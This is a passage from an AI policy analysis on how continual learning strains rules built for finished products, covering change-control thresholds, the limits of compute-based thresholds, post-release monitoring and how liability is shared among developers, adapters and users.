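The company could close most of this gap by comparing each snapshot with the last one that had a full evaluation, and repeating the evaluation once the total change passed a set threshold. FDA's comparison with the original device and China's comparison with the last registered version both work this way. The tests would still have the statistical limits of any release gate.

### Rules written for a finished product

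In *Position*, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI criticize most AI rules and company policies for treating a model's abilities as the result of the computation and data used to train it. A model can also become more capable after release if people give it better tools, more time to think, or access to secret data. Continual learning would be another way for it to gain abilities, and could also weaken its safety training.

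Wilf-Townsend makes a similar argument about laws that select models by the amount of computation used in training, as parts of the AI Act and California's SB 53 do. If a model can gain abilities in use, the amount of training computation becomes a less reliable sign of which models are dangerous. Some scholars would prefer to regulate the company and its safety practices. Wilf-Townsend thinks continual learning could weaken this approach too, because important changes would happen after the company had finished its work.

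This criticism is strongest against rules that require only a test before release. It is weaker against change control plans, which regulate the process of changing a product, and against the duties to monitor a product after release in the AI Act and the code of practice. Goemans and colleagues themselves want to add to the existing rules rather than replace them, and they suggest monitoring after release as a possible way to reduce the risks of continual learning.

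In medicine, though, monitoring has been poor at detecting slow changes. Afdideh and colleagues cite a review of 943 reports of harm or malfunction involving AI devices in the FDA's database. A gradual loss of accuracy is not a reportable event, so the database doesn't record it. Each wrong diagnosis might look like an ordinary mistake, and nobody would notice that mistakes were becoming more common. A law on learning systems would therefore need to require regular performance measurements as well as accident reports.

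Wilf-Townsend also considers having regulators examine individual copies of a model, but continuous monitoring of each user's copy would threaten privacy. Another option is to regulate how developers allow their models to learn, which would put the duty on the people who understand the technology best. Regulators could combine this with technical limits on updates. This approach would work only while the developer controlled the learning process, and the developer would lose that control if users ran the model on their own computers.

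Responsibility for harm would be harder to settle. In Wilf-Townsend's example, a developer trains a model that does not discriminate by race, and a software company adapts it for the insurance industry. An insurance agent then uses it for months and unintentionally teaches it to discriminate against clients. The agent caused the change but probably could not have detected it. The developer could have tested for it but never saw the agent's version, and the software company chose to sell a learning product for a use where discrimination was a known risk. Making the agent alone liable would do little to prevent the harm. A law could instead make whoever supplies the learning process responsible for testing what it produces, and hold users liable when they deliberately train a model to break the law.
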